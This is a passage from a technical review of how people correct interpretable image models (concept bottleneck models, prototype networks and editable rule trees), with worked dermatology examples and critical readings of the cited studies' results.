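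Pigmentation is the most uncertain sign and the quickest to check, but checking it would move the probability only to 0.38 or 0.48, and the label would stay "benign". The vessels have the most influence but take half a minute to check. The veil has the highest score because checking it can change the label and takes five seconds.

If the doctor finds a veil, she can stop, because the score stays positive whatever the other two signs are. If she doesn't, the label depends only on the vessels, so she never needs to check the pigmentation. Checking the veil first therefore takes 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 26 seconds on average, compared with 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 33 seconds if she starts with the vessels.

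The choice depends on γ, the weight given to checking time. With γ below about 0.3, the vessels would come first. Dividing the expected change by the checking time removes the need to set γ and gives the same result as the table, with 0.053 per second for the veil, 0.016 for pigmentation and 0.011 for the vessels.

### Training a model to receive corrections

All of these policies work on a finished model, which may have been trained without any corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning to Receive Help* that such training does not reward a model for using corrections well. Their model, IntCEM, is trained with simulated corrections.

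IntCEM builds on concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two learned vectors instead of one number. One vector stands for the concept being present (c⁺) and the other for it being absent (c⁻), and the label predictor receives a mixture of the two:

p̂ · c⁺ + (1 − p̂) · c⁻

A person who corrects the concept sets p̂ to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives one of the vectors unmixed. For each training example, the procedure works like this:

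1. The program sets about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, to their true values.
2. A learned policy picks further concepts one at a time, up to about six, and the program corrects those too.
3. The program compares the predicted label with the true one before and after step 2. An error after T further corrections counts 1.1ᵀ times as much as an error before them, or 1.8 times for six corrections.
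4. The policy learns to imitate an oracle that knows the right label and always picks the concept whose true value raises that label's probability most.

Without any corrections, IntCEM classified 78.0% of the birds correctly, slightly less than an ordinary concept embedding model (79.0%). Correcting a quarter of the concepts at random improved accuracy by about ten percent on the birds and on photographs of celebrities. The learned policy chose concepts at least as well as CooP and ran up to twice as fast. IntCEM also responded better than the other models to corrections of randomly chosen concepts, so part of the benefit comes from its training.

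Training for corrections has two side effects. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more concept leakage in IntCEM than in the other models. Leakage is information about the label that a model's concept outputs carry beyond the concept values. In an ordinary bottleneck, overwriting a concept value also erases the leaked information, which can make the prediction worse. IntCEM's vectors can still carry that information after a correction, so part of the resulting gain in accuracy may come from information the doctor can't see in the concept list. IntCEM also responds more strongly to any correction, including a wrong or malicious one.

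### One order for every case

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, fix the order of the concepts before training. Their method first takes the concept that shares the most information with the label, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

I(cᵢ; y) − average of I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over the concepts already chosen

I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises overlap. For example, once "red breast" has been chosen, "red chest" adds almost no information, so a concept such as beak shape comes next.

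The model has several label predictors, called heads. One uses only the first 8 concepts, another the first 16, another the first 32, and so on up to the full list. All the heads train together. A person who has time for 16 checks corrects the first 16 concepts and uses the head for 16, so the unchecked concepts don't affect the prediction.

This design avoids a problem with correcting only part of an ordinary model. A head that uses all 112 bird concepts learned from the detector's graded outputs. After 16 corrections, it receives 16 definite answers mixed with 96 graded predictions, a combination it never saw in training. Chen and colleagues measured the loss:

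| Concepts corrected | Matching head | Full head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88.7% | 83.0% | 5.7 points |
| 32 | 98.5% | 91.9% | 6.5 points |

The full head still improves on its uncorrected accuracy of 73.2%, but other partly corrected models get worse. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the accuracy of jointly trained models dipped partway through a series of random group corrections, which the paper attributes to leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can increase the error. Both papers reduce the problem by limiting how much extra information the concept outputs can carry. A clinic should therefore test its model with the number of corrections its staff can make, because a model that does well with every concept corrected may not do well with only three.

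Chen and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a face is labelled "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Its accuracy was about 80% without corrections and nearly perfect after three, which they take to mean that the other 37 concepts are redundant.

The published ranking casts doubt on this. The paper describes "attractive" as the target and the remaining attributes as the concepts, but "attractive" is also first in the list of 40 concepts. The scores suggest that this first concept is the label itself. If it is, every other concept's overlap with it would equal that other concept's relevance, and all of them would score exactly zero in the second round. Five o'clock shadow, in second place, has a relevance of 0.0020, an overlap of 0.0020 and a score of zero. If the experiment used this list, the first check revealed the label,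 and the result doesn't show that checking three real concepts is enough.

The bird results don't have this problem, but reaching them takes many more checks. On LAD, a collection of objects and animals tested here with 256 concepts, accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections. Chen and colleagues compared their order with a random one and with one based on a trained model's weights, which did about equally well. They did not compare it with a policy that chooses concepts case by case. Chauhan and colleagues had already found that a fixed order beats random choice and that choosing case by case does better than both, so CooP would have been a more demanding comparison.

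Chen and colleagues also prove that the expected number of checks can grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K, rather than in proportion to K. The proof assumes that each level of the order has r times as many concepts as the one before, and that the probability of having to go one level deeper is multiplied by γ at each level. Logarithmic growth requires γ = 1/r, which is 0.5 if each level doubles the number of concepts. The value they fitted on the birds is 0.96, and the fit is loose. If that is the factor per doubling, the theorem gives growth of about K^0.95, which is almost proportional to K. The expected number also includes only the checks made until the prediction becomes correct, and a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis can't tell when that happens.

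### True answers and equal prices

Curves of accuracy against the number of checks usually count every concept as the same amount of effort. Shin and colleagues also tried weighting each concept by its recorded annotation time. Expected change still beat random choice, but the first concepts it selected took longer than average to annotate, so the most informative concepts may also be the slowest to check.

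The curves also assume that the answers are correct, since a program normally looks them up. On the bird dataset, this makes some unanswerable questions look useful. Chauhan and colleagues praise CooP for asking about an under-tail in shadow and the shape of folded wings, which the model can't infer from the photograph. A person may not be able to see them either, but the program can answer because the stored labels describe the species. In a clinic, such a question is useful only if the doctor can examine the patient or has another image.

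The software should also offer a "can't tell" button for concepts that aren't visible, which leaves the model's prediction for that concept unchanged. Some experiments instead set such concepts to zero, as if the feature were absent. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A hidden wing may well be black, and recording "not black" pushes the model away from the right species.

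Shin and colleagues also found that species-level labels can cause accurate corrections to worsen predictions. Most black terns in the collection have black underparts, but a few have white ones. For those few, an intervention helped only when it changed the colour to black, even though the photograph showed white. When they trained and tested a model with each photograph's own labels instead, correcting concepts chosen at random or by uncertainty no longer reduced the prediction error. Even when the program corrected the largest concept errors first, the prediction error started to rise again after about ten corrections.

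Few studies have people supply the answers. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts' changes generally lowered the model's accuracy, although it stayed close to the original after one to three changes. Lay participants improved an inaccurate model but made an accurate one worse. Some may have changed values just to see how the prediction would change, so a system that stores corrections for later cases should let people try out a value without saving it.

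## Reusing a correction on similar cases

When a doctor marks "irregular streaks" as present in a basic concept bottleneck model, the predictions for other signs stay the same, even for signs that usually appear with streaks. Her correction also doesn't carry over to the next photograph. A program can reuse the correction by updating related concepts in the same case, or by storing it and applying it to later cases. Both methods infer answers for things she didn't check, and some of those answers will be wrong.

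### Updating related concepts

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network between the concept detector and the label predictor. The network takes the concept values, including any a person has corrected, and predicts the unchecked concepts again without changing the person's answers.

To train this network, a program simulates a series of corrections. It replaces the most uncertain concept with its true value, lets the network update the rest, chooses the next concept from the updated values, and repeats this until it has gone through all the concepts. The network learns to reduce the concept errors over all these steps. This requires no labels beyond those used to train the bottleneck, which can stay frozen.

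On the CUB bird photographs, a model needed about 16 checks instead of 24 to reach 93.9% accuracy, the level it reaches when every concept is corrected. Each check covered a group of related concepts and would take about 2.8 seconds, as estimated from CUB's records, so eight fewer checks save about 22 seconds per photograph. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 attributes, reaching 98% accuracy took 12 checks instead of 19. Singhi and colleagues also report a saving of more than 70% on AwA2, but that is for reducing concept error, not for getting the label right.

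The gain was small on celebrity photographs, which the paper attributes to a short list of noisy concepts. Results on CUB may also overstate the method's benefit, because its concepts are labelled by species, so a few answers can identify the species and therefore every remaining concept value. The unchecked signs of a skin lesion would be harder to infer, even from the diagnosis.

The network also adapts to the order of the checks used in training. When checks were chosen at random, a network trained on uncertainty-based checks did worse than one trained on random checks. If doctors will choose which signs to check, the training should imitate how they choose.

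### An example with two signs

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an explicit formula for the update. Their model works with logits, the logarithms of the odds that a concept is present. It predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each logit, and a correlation ρ for each pair. When a person's answer moves the first logit from μ₁ to η₁, the mean of the second becomes

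μ₂ + ρ · (σ₂ / σ₁) · (η₁ − μ₁)

An answer known with certainty would have an infinite logit, so the program must use a finite value, η₁. Koh and colleagues used a fixed high or low value taken from the training data. If the model's prediction is already more extreme than that value, the shift goes the wrong way, so confirming one sign lowers the predicted probability of related signs. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit toward the answer, up to the edge of a 99% confidence region, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a single concept.

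Suppose the skin classifier gives irregular streaks a probability of 0.2 and irregular dots 0.4. Their logits are −1.39 and −0.41, with a correlation of 0.6 and standard deviations of 1. The doctor marks the streaks as present, which raises their logit by 2.58. The logit for the dots then rises by 0.6 × 2.58 = 1.55, from −0.41 to 1.14, which is a probability of 0.76.

If the lesion already has one point for irregular pigmentation, correcting the streaks brings its score to 2, which is still benign. Counting the dots as present makes it 3, so the lesion goes for further evaluation after the doctor gives one answer instead of two. (The real model averages the label over many sampled combinations instead of rounding.) However, the model estimates that the dots are absent in about a quarter of such cases, so the software should show the doctor which signs she confirmed and which the model inferred.

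With a single answer, the formula always gives a shift of 2.58 standard deviations. When she confirms streaks that the model had rated at 95%, the rating for dots therefore rises as much as when she corrects a bad miss, even though her confirmation adds almost no information.

In tests on artificial data, birds and everyday objects, the stochastic model gained accuracy faster than an ordinary bottleneck, especially with only a few corrections. An older design that predicts each concept from the previous ones matched it only when nearly all concepts had been corrected, and took 15 times as long to make predictions. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds the correlations to a finished model. This took 740 seconds of training on the bird data, compared with 8,134 for a stochastic model trained from scratch. Switching the addition off restores the original predictions exactly, which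 could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already approved. The paper reports tests of this method on one dataset.

### Which links to follow

Two signs can be correlated in the training data for reasons that don't hold in the clinic. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this objection to the stochastic model and passes corrections only from a concept to those it influences in a causal graph. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) passes them from parent to child concepts through learned rules, and *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) computes the updates exactly from a given graph. A causal graph can also block useful updates. If a tumour causes both streaks and dots, and neither causes the other, a method that passes corrections only from cause to effect won't update the dots when someone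 corrects the streaks, even though dots are more likely when streaks are present.

Other designs spread corrections between neighbours in a learned graph, as in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), or down a hierarchy of concepts. With the hierarchy in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), suppressing a wrongly active concept fixed the label for 19% more images than in a model without a hierarchy. But linking concepts doesn't guarantee that correcting one will have any effect. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting concepts that influence the label only through other concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. Those other concepts seemed to rely mainly on information from the image and hardly at all on the concepts linked to them as parents.

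When a model uses a wrong answer to update other concepts, it can make those wrong too. The original tests of both the realignment network and the stochastic model used true answers. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about 80% of the time, on a task that sorts pictures of robots into two types. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting up to one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8% with true answers and to 88.6% with the expert's answers. They also tested an energy-based bottleneck, which Singhi and colleagues describe as another way to update the remaining concepts automatically. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.4% after up to three true corrections, and to 81.4% after up to three from the expert. The test doesn't show how much of the fall was caused by the automatic updates.

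### Storing corrections for later cases

Steinmann and colleagues built the concept bottleneck memory model, CB2M, to reuse corrections on other inputs. It keeps the concept detector g and the label predictor f as they are and adds two linked memories. The mistake memory stores an encoding of each photograph that the model got wrong, which is the list of numbers that enters the last layer of g. The intervention memory stores the concept values that a person supplied for that photograph. A new photograph then goes through these steps:

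1. The detector g computes its encoding.
2. The program finds the stored mistake whose encoding is closest, measured by Euclidean distance.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, the program replaces the predicted concept values with the stored correction. Otherwise it keeps the predictions.
4. The label predictor f computes the label.

The mistake memory can also work alone, selecting photographs that resemble several earlier mistakes for a person to check. It identified the model's mistakes with an AUC of 0.85 on bird photographs with a coloured patch that had revealed the species in training, compared with 0.77 for choosing the least confident predictions. Both methods could learn from a few images without patches.

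To set the threshold, Steinmann and colleagues fill the memories with mistakes from a validation set and their true concept values, then look for the largest threshold at which reuse doesn't reduce accuracy on the training set. Trying a threshold requires no training, so the search takes little compute. But because repaired cases can offset harmed ones, reuse at the largest threshold that passes may harm almost as many cases as it repairs. Choosing the threshold with the largest net gain would be safer.

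### How well the memory worked on birds

In the main bird test, a program stored corrections for the model's mistakes on the CUB test photographs. It then altered the same photographs with blur, noise, colour changes or blacked-out areas, and CB2M reused the corrections on the altered copies. Class accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the copies that the memory selected, but only from 64.8% to 69.1% overall, because the memory selected an average of only 289 out of about 5,900 photographs and missed 87% of the model's mistakes.

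The paper also reports that concept accuracy rose from 94.7% to 98.7% over the whole set. Corrections to 289 photographs can't explain that four-point rise, because they would add only about 0.6 points by the paper's figures for the selected copies.

This was an easy test of reuse because the corrections were simulated, assumed to be true, and taken from the same photographs that the program then altered. The result shows that CB2M can recognise a photograph it has seen before, which is easier than recognising the same fault on a different bird. If a stored correction covers every concept, f gets no information from the new photograph, so the model repeats the label of the old case. A clinic could limit this by storing only the signs that the doctor changed.

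### Storing or retraining

The same corrections can instead serve as training data. Steinmann and colleagues compared CB2M with fine-tuning, which continues training the existing model on the corrected cases. Besides the birds, they used handwritten digits, where the concept is the digit and the label is whether it is odd or even. One training set contained very few nines, and another had colours that revealed the digit, though they did not in the test set.

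| Test | No reuse | Stored corrections | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning did better on two of the three tests, by a wide margin on the coloured digits. It can change the model's predictions for any input, while CB2M's memory affects only inputs that closely match a stored case. But fine-tuning also needed more computation. The fine-tuned bird model reached 67.4% after one pass through the correction data, less than CB2M, and took ten passes to reach 74.7%. CB2M needs no training, and a new correction takes effect as soon as it is stored.

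Stored corrections are easier to undo than corrections made by fine-tuning. If a doctor finds that she misjudged some streaks last month, she can delete that entry. With fine-tuning, the error becomes part of the model's weights, and removing it means going back to an earlier version and retraining without it. People can also inspect the memory, which makes careless or malicious entries easier to find.

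Steinmann and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. A clinic could store corrections as they come in and fine-tune the model every few months. But fine-tuning g changes its encodings, so the clinic would have to keep the original photographs, re-encode them and reset the threshold.

Neither approach is worth much effort if the remaining mistakes have nothing in common. On ordinary handwritten digits, where the model was already 97.7% accurate, CB2M found no similar cases on which to reuse a correction.

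### Look-alikes

Suppose the detector missed the streaks on one lesion and the doctor added them. A later lesion has a similar encoding and a blue-whitish veil but no streaks, and the model correctly gives it 2 points. CB2M then reuses the doctor's correction and adds streaks, which raises the score to 3 and sends a benign lesion for further evaluation. The opposite error is worse, because a stored "no streaks" correction could remove a point from a melanoma that scores exactly 3 and change its label to "benign".

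The distance between encodings may not prevent this. The detector probably missed the streaks because its encoding doesn't clearly separate lesions with streaks from those without, and CB2M uses the same encoding to find similar lesions.

In a harder test, Steinmann and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, then used it with stored corrections on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy on the 7,809 matched images rose from 39.9% to 60.8%, and concept accuracy reached 87.3%. If each stored correction set all ten digit concepts, a correction for the wrong digit would get two of them wrong, so 87.3% concept accuracy would mean that about 64% of the matched images received the wrong digit. Many of these images still got the right label because the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one.

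Accuracy on the cases that CB2M selected fell as the memory grew, because more stored mistakes cover more of the encoding space and make false matches more likely.

The same problem affects language-model agents that store corrections from earlier tasks. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests such memories on tasks that resemble an earlier one but lack the condition that made the earlier correction right. Using memory made the outcome worse in 27.6% of cases with ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, and in 11.8% with the paper's own method. Both systems found stored guidance for about nine tasks in ten, so the difference came from whether the guidance suited the task.

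### When reuse breaks even

Suppose a correction is reused on M matching cases, repairing a share r of them and harming a share h. The net gain is M(r − h) correct cases. A harmed case was right before reuse and wrong afterwards, so h can't exceed the share of cases that were right before or the share that are wrong afterwards. Steinmann and colleagues don't report r and h separately, but this puts an upper limit on h in their tests.

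| Test | Matches | Right before | Right after | Net gain | Most that could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 289 | 5.0% | 88.7% | 242 | 14 |
| Digits with few nines | 416 | 22.5% | 93.7% | 296 | 26 |
| Coloured digits | 913 | 20.1% | 85.9% | 601 | 129 |
| House numbers | 7,809 | 39.9% | 60.8% | 1,632 | 3,061 |

The house numbers have the largest net gain, but up to 3,061 images may have gone from right to wrong.

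To compare this with human time, let v be the time that one repair saves, c the cost of one harmed case in the same unit, and U the time needed to set up and maintain the memory. Reuse saves time overall if

M(r·v − h·c) > U

Suppose each repair saves the doctor 70 seconds, the time it takes to check seven signs at ten seconds each. Suppose also that each harmed case loses the doctor ten times as much time, that the memory takes five hours to set up and maintain, and that it repairs 60% of matches.

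| Share harmed | Saving per match | Matches needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 s | 429 |
| 2% | 28 s | 643 |
| 5% | 7 s | 2,571 |
| 6% | 0 s | never |

If a harm counts ten times as much as a repair, r must be more than ten times h. The altered birds meet this condition even if all 14 possible harms occurred. The house numbers would meet it only if reuse harmed fewer than 2.3% of matches, but the reported figures are consistent with harm to as many as 39%.

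The saving of 70 seconds also assumes that the doctor no longer inspects matched lesions. If she still checks every sign, reuse saves only the moment it takes to tick a box and may never recover the five hours. She could instead check a random sample of 100 matches, which takes about two hours, and estimate r and h from it. If none of the 100 is harmed, the true share of harmed matches is probably below 3%. At 3%, reuse would still save 21 seconds per match and recover the five hours after 857 matches.

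## Editing prototypes, rules and features instead of single cases

A global edit affects every input that uses the edited prototype, rule or feature, whereas a memory of corrections helps only with cases that resemble a stored one. If a ruler prototype pushes 3,000 photographs towards "suspicious", removing it can replace 3,000 individual corrections.

An edit to a prototype, rule or feature also applies to cases the model was getting right. Suppose a model misclassifies 40 of 1,000 lesions because of the same fault and classifies the other 960 correctly. An edit that corrects 36 of the 40 but makes the model misclassify 4% of the 960 adds about 38 new mistakes, so the model becomes slightly less accurate.

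### Teaching a network to forget a prototype

Prototype networks suit global edits because a shortcut can affect the prediction only if some prototype responds to it. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, use this fact in ProtoPDebug, a method for networks whose prototypes match parts of an image:

1. For each prototype, the program shows the training images on which it responds most strongly (five or ten in their tests) and highlights the region.
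2. The person marks regions that show a shortcut, and can also mark regions worth keeping.
3. The program cuts out the marked regions and stores their encodings as "forbidden" or "valid", either for one class or for all classes.
4. It retrains the network with two extra penalties and returns to step 1, until the person finds no more shortcuts.

The penalties are

L_forget = (1/C) Σ_y max act(p, f)

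L_remember = −(1/C) Σ_y min act(p, v)

where C is the number of classes, p is a prototype of class y, f is a region forbidden for that class and v is a valid one. The response act depends on the distance d between the two encodings:

act = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

With the paper's setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, a prototype identical to a forbidden region has a response of 18.4, compared with 0.7 for one at a distance of 1. The penalty therefore pushes prototypes away from forbidden regions during training. It stays in place in later rounds, which makes the network less likely to learn the same shortcut again.

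In one test, the network had to recognise five bird species, and three of them had a coloured square in every training image. After three corrections, one per colour, the network performed as well as one trained without the squares. An older method that uses pixel masks gained nothing from three masks, and didn't reach that level even with masks for every training image. Outlining all 150 original images at 79 seconds each would take over three hours. However, the researchers had inserted the squares themselves, so nobody had to search for an unknown fault.

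With natural backgrounds, fixing one shortcut sometimes led to another. One prototype, once corrected to ignore tree branches, responded to a chain in the background instead. The network needed two rounds of corrections before every prototype looked acceptable. On the five species that received corrections, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Bontempelli and colleagues had picked these species because their backgrounds misled the network most, so gains on other species would probably be smaller.

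They also tried the method on a COVID-19 classifier for chest x-rays. Three rounds of corrections raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from other collections. The corrections covered only obvious faults, such as prototypes that responded to areas outside the body. Shortcuts were so common in these x-rays that the last round also needed examples of regions to keep.

### Removing a prototype without retraining

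ProtoPDebug has to retrain after each round, and its penalties discourage forbidden prototypes without ruling them out. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid both problems by computing a large set of good models in advance. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. Their system, Proto-RSet, approximates part of this set by keeping a trained network's image encoder and prototypes fixed and varying only the weights w that connect prototypes to classes.

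Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change, alone or together. The weights that keep the loss below a limit θ form an ellipsoid, which a program can search quickly. In most of their tests, Donnelly and colleagues set θ at 10% above the lowest loss. To remove a prototype, the program searches the ellipsoid for a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, it reports that the prototype can't be removed.

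Suppose the lowest loss is 0.50, so the limit is 0.55 and the model can afford an increase of 0.05. A ruler prototype and a streak prototype each have a weight of 1, and H has 0.2 for each weight alone and 0.15 for the pair. Setting the ruler's weight to zero raises the loss by ½ × 0.2 = 0.10, which is too much. If the streak prototype's weight also rises to 1.75, the increase is only

½ × (0.2 − 2 × 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75²) = 0.044

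so the program can remove the ruler. If the value for the pair were 0.05, the two prototypes would overlap less. The smallest possible increase would then be 0.094, and the program would refuse.

Once the original network was trained, calculating the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and network. Removing a prototype then took a few seconds at most, and accuracy stayed steady while a program removed up to 100 prototypes at random. If no acceptable model meets a user's requirements, Proto-RSet can draw new candidate prototypes from the training images and apply the same requirements to the larger set.

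Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on a skin lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. They found ten that missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. After they removed nine of these, test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet did not let them remove the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

This warning is useful, but it doesn't show that the tenth prototype is medically sound. Proto-RSet accepts or rejects a removal based on the loss on the training data. Removing a shortcut that predicts the label well there raises the loss, so the program may reject the removal. If the test images contain the same shortcut, the drop in test accuracy doesn't show that the prototype is sound either. In their user study, Donnelly and colleagues knew that the training data was faulty, so they raised the limit to 20% above the lowest loss. A doctor who gets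 such a warning should look at images without the suspected shortcut before giving up on the edit.

### How much time a prototype edit saves

For the user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training images of 100 of the 200 species in the CUB bird dataset. They asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that responded only to a square. The researchers considered 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes clearly faulty. Fifty-one people finished the task, but the researchers rejected 20 of them for either finding fewer than a tenth of the 27 faulty prototypes or removing more than two prototypes that came from images without squares.

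The remaining 31 people removed 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes on average. That is about 25 seconds per removal, or 1.3 seconds for each prototype in the model. To find the squares image by image, a person would look through nearly 6,000 training images and mark about 3,000 of them. At 4 seconds to look at each image and 11 seconds to mark one, this would take about 16 hours.

The researchers then gave each person's removals to three other methods and measured the computing time:

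| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 min | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set them to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 min | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Donnelly and colleagues say Proto-RSet needs about a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's time, but that ratio covers only computing. With either method, someone also has to look at the prototypes, which took roughly half an hour in this comparison. Adding that to ProtoPDebug's 93.7 minutes gives about two hours in total, nearly four times as long as with Proto-RSet. If the person can do other work while the network retrains, Proto-RSet saves even less human time. Its speed matters most when the person wants to see the result of one edit before choosing the next.

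Proto-RSet also followed participants' feedback more closely. One participant found all 27 faulty prototypes. In the model ProtoPDebug produced from that person's feedback, 6.3% of the prototypes (21) still responded mainly to a coloured square, compared with 0.5% (7) in Proto-RSet's model. The counts are closer than the percentages because ProtoPDebug's model used far fewer prototypes. The participant had not marked the 7 that remained in Proto-RSet's model, so another round of feedback could remove them. With ProtoPDebug, marking a prototype again wouldn't guarantee its removal.

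The researchers had to discard the work of two people in five, even though the squares were easy to see. They could identify bad work because they knew where the faults were, which a clinic wouldn't know. A small model is quick to inspect, however. Looking at ten images for each of the skin classifier's 21 prototypes would take 14 minutes at 4 seconds per image, while marking the patches in Rieger and colleagues' photographs by hand would take about 50 hours. Inspecting the prototypes is enough only if the patch has a prototype of its own.

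### Predicting what people would say about a prototype

A bird model can have 2,000 prototypes, and retraining can produce new ones that people must inspect. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, R3, that reduces this work by training a second network to predict people's ratings. First, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk see a photograph with a prototype's response highlighted and rate it from 1 to 5. The rating depends on how much of the highlight covers the bird, with an optional adjustment for how characteristic the body part is.

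Six workers rated each of 700 pairs of a photograph and a prototype. Li and colleagues averaged the six ratings and used 500 pairs to train the rating network, called a reward model. It learns from comparisons, with the probability that people prefer highlight a to highlight b given by

P(a over b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

where r is the predicted reward. Comparing the 500 pairs with each other, and leaving out near ties, produced about 49,000 training examples. The reward model ranked 90% of the test comparisons in the same order as people did.

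R3 then improves the prototypes in three steps. It moves mediocre ones towards image regions with a high reward, replaces the worst with randomly chosen regions that pass a reward threshold, and retrains the whole network. Retraining is essential, since in one network the first two steps reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 50.4%, and retraining raised it to 79.6%. Five of the six networks ended up slightly more accurate than before, and one slightly less. The share of the response that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87% on average.

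Too few ratings make the model worse. The six networks combined had an accuracy of 82.9% before R3. After R3, their accuracy was 77.7% with 100 rated pairs, 80.2% with 200, 83.1% with 300 (about the same as before) and 84.4% with 500. Six people rated each pair, so 300 pairs took 1,800 judgements and 500 took 3,000. Assuming ten seconds per judgement, that is 5 hours of work for 300 pairs and 8.3 hours for 500. One reward model can score the prototypes of several networks, which spreads the rating effort across them, but photographs of cars needed a new reward model.

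The reward model also can't detect a prototype that responds to the head of one bird and the wing of another, because each rating covers a single photograph. Li and colleagues add that people may give low ratings to features, such as texture, that look odd but help the prediction. In the skin classifier, a crowd worker could judge whether a highlight covers the lesion, but judging whether it covers a meaningful sign would take a dermatologist.

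### Splitting a prototype with two meanings

Removing a prototype that responds to both rulers and irregular streaks would remove the ruler shortcut but also lose the streaks. YoursProtoP, the method in *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), lets the user split such a prototype instead. It first makes a copy of the prototype with the same weights. The user sorts the image regions that the original prototype responds to into concept A, concept B or "something else". The program then trains the original to respond to A and the copy to B, keeping most of the network fixed, and finally refits the two prototypes' weights.

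To save the user from checking hundreds of prototypes, a program first measures how similar the regions under each prototype are to one another. It then looks for prototypes whose regions fall into separate groups and shows the user the ten with the greatest difference between groups.

Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Average time for ten prototypes | Decisions | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between users | Agreement with the program |
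|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6 min 9 s | 120 | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| Cars | 9 min 45 s | 113 | 84% | 87% | 78% |
| Pets | 7 min 58 s | 95 | 80% | 50% | 54% |

Each decision took 3 to 5 seconds, so reviewing ten prototypes is quick. But the participants were judging their own splits, which may have made their answers more favourable.

People sorted the regions of the bird images almost exactly as the program did, so their input added little. Splitting ten prototypes automatically left the bird model's accuracy at 84.3% and raised purity, the share of regions that show a prototype's most common body part, from 0.84 to 0.90. On the pet images, people disagreed with the program and with each other, possibly because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts. Two dermatologists who share a model would have to settle such disagreements before splitting any prototypes.

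Splitting prototypes also risks lowering accuracy, which fell on artificial birds as the number of splits grew. It therefore makes sense to split a prototype only when its mixed meaning interferes with another edit or confuses the people who use the explanation.

### Editing rules with help from a program

Rules are easier to read than prototypes, but people find it hard to choose good numbers for them. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave 14 students a plain editor for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no tests. The students wrote rules to predict income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. They often asked for help with thresholds, such as what counts as high blood pressure, and some abandoned their rules after several rounds of small changes did not help.

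Chen and colleagues then built CoExplain, which converts a person's decision tree into a neural network with the same structure, so that training can adjust it. A test such as "diameter ≥ 6 mm" becomes a unit whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the diameter passes 6. If two tests must both hold, with outputs p and q, the network computes

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

The user can ask for two kinds of improvement. A threshold update leaves the structure alone and changes only the numbers, perhaps from 6 mm to 5.4, and she can lock any number she wants to keep. A structure update can also add, remove or rearrange tests. To limit how far it departs from her rules, CoExplain minimises

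L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_structure

L_data measures errors on the training labels, L_behaviour measures disagreement with the predictions of the user's tree, and L_structure counts the nodes the update inserts, deletes or changes. Two sliders set the weights λ_b and λ_t. The suggested tree appears next to the user's own, with the accuracy of both and a list of changes, and the user can accept all or part of it.

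In a study with 43 people, one group could only read the AI's rules, another could edit them by hand, and a third could edit them with CoExplain. Both editing groups understood the model better than the read-only group, and their models matched their own reasoning more closely. The CoExplain group made fewer edits and took less time than the group that edited by hand. Both groups edited rules, so the study doesn't show whether editing rules takes less time than correcting individual cases.

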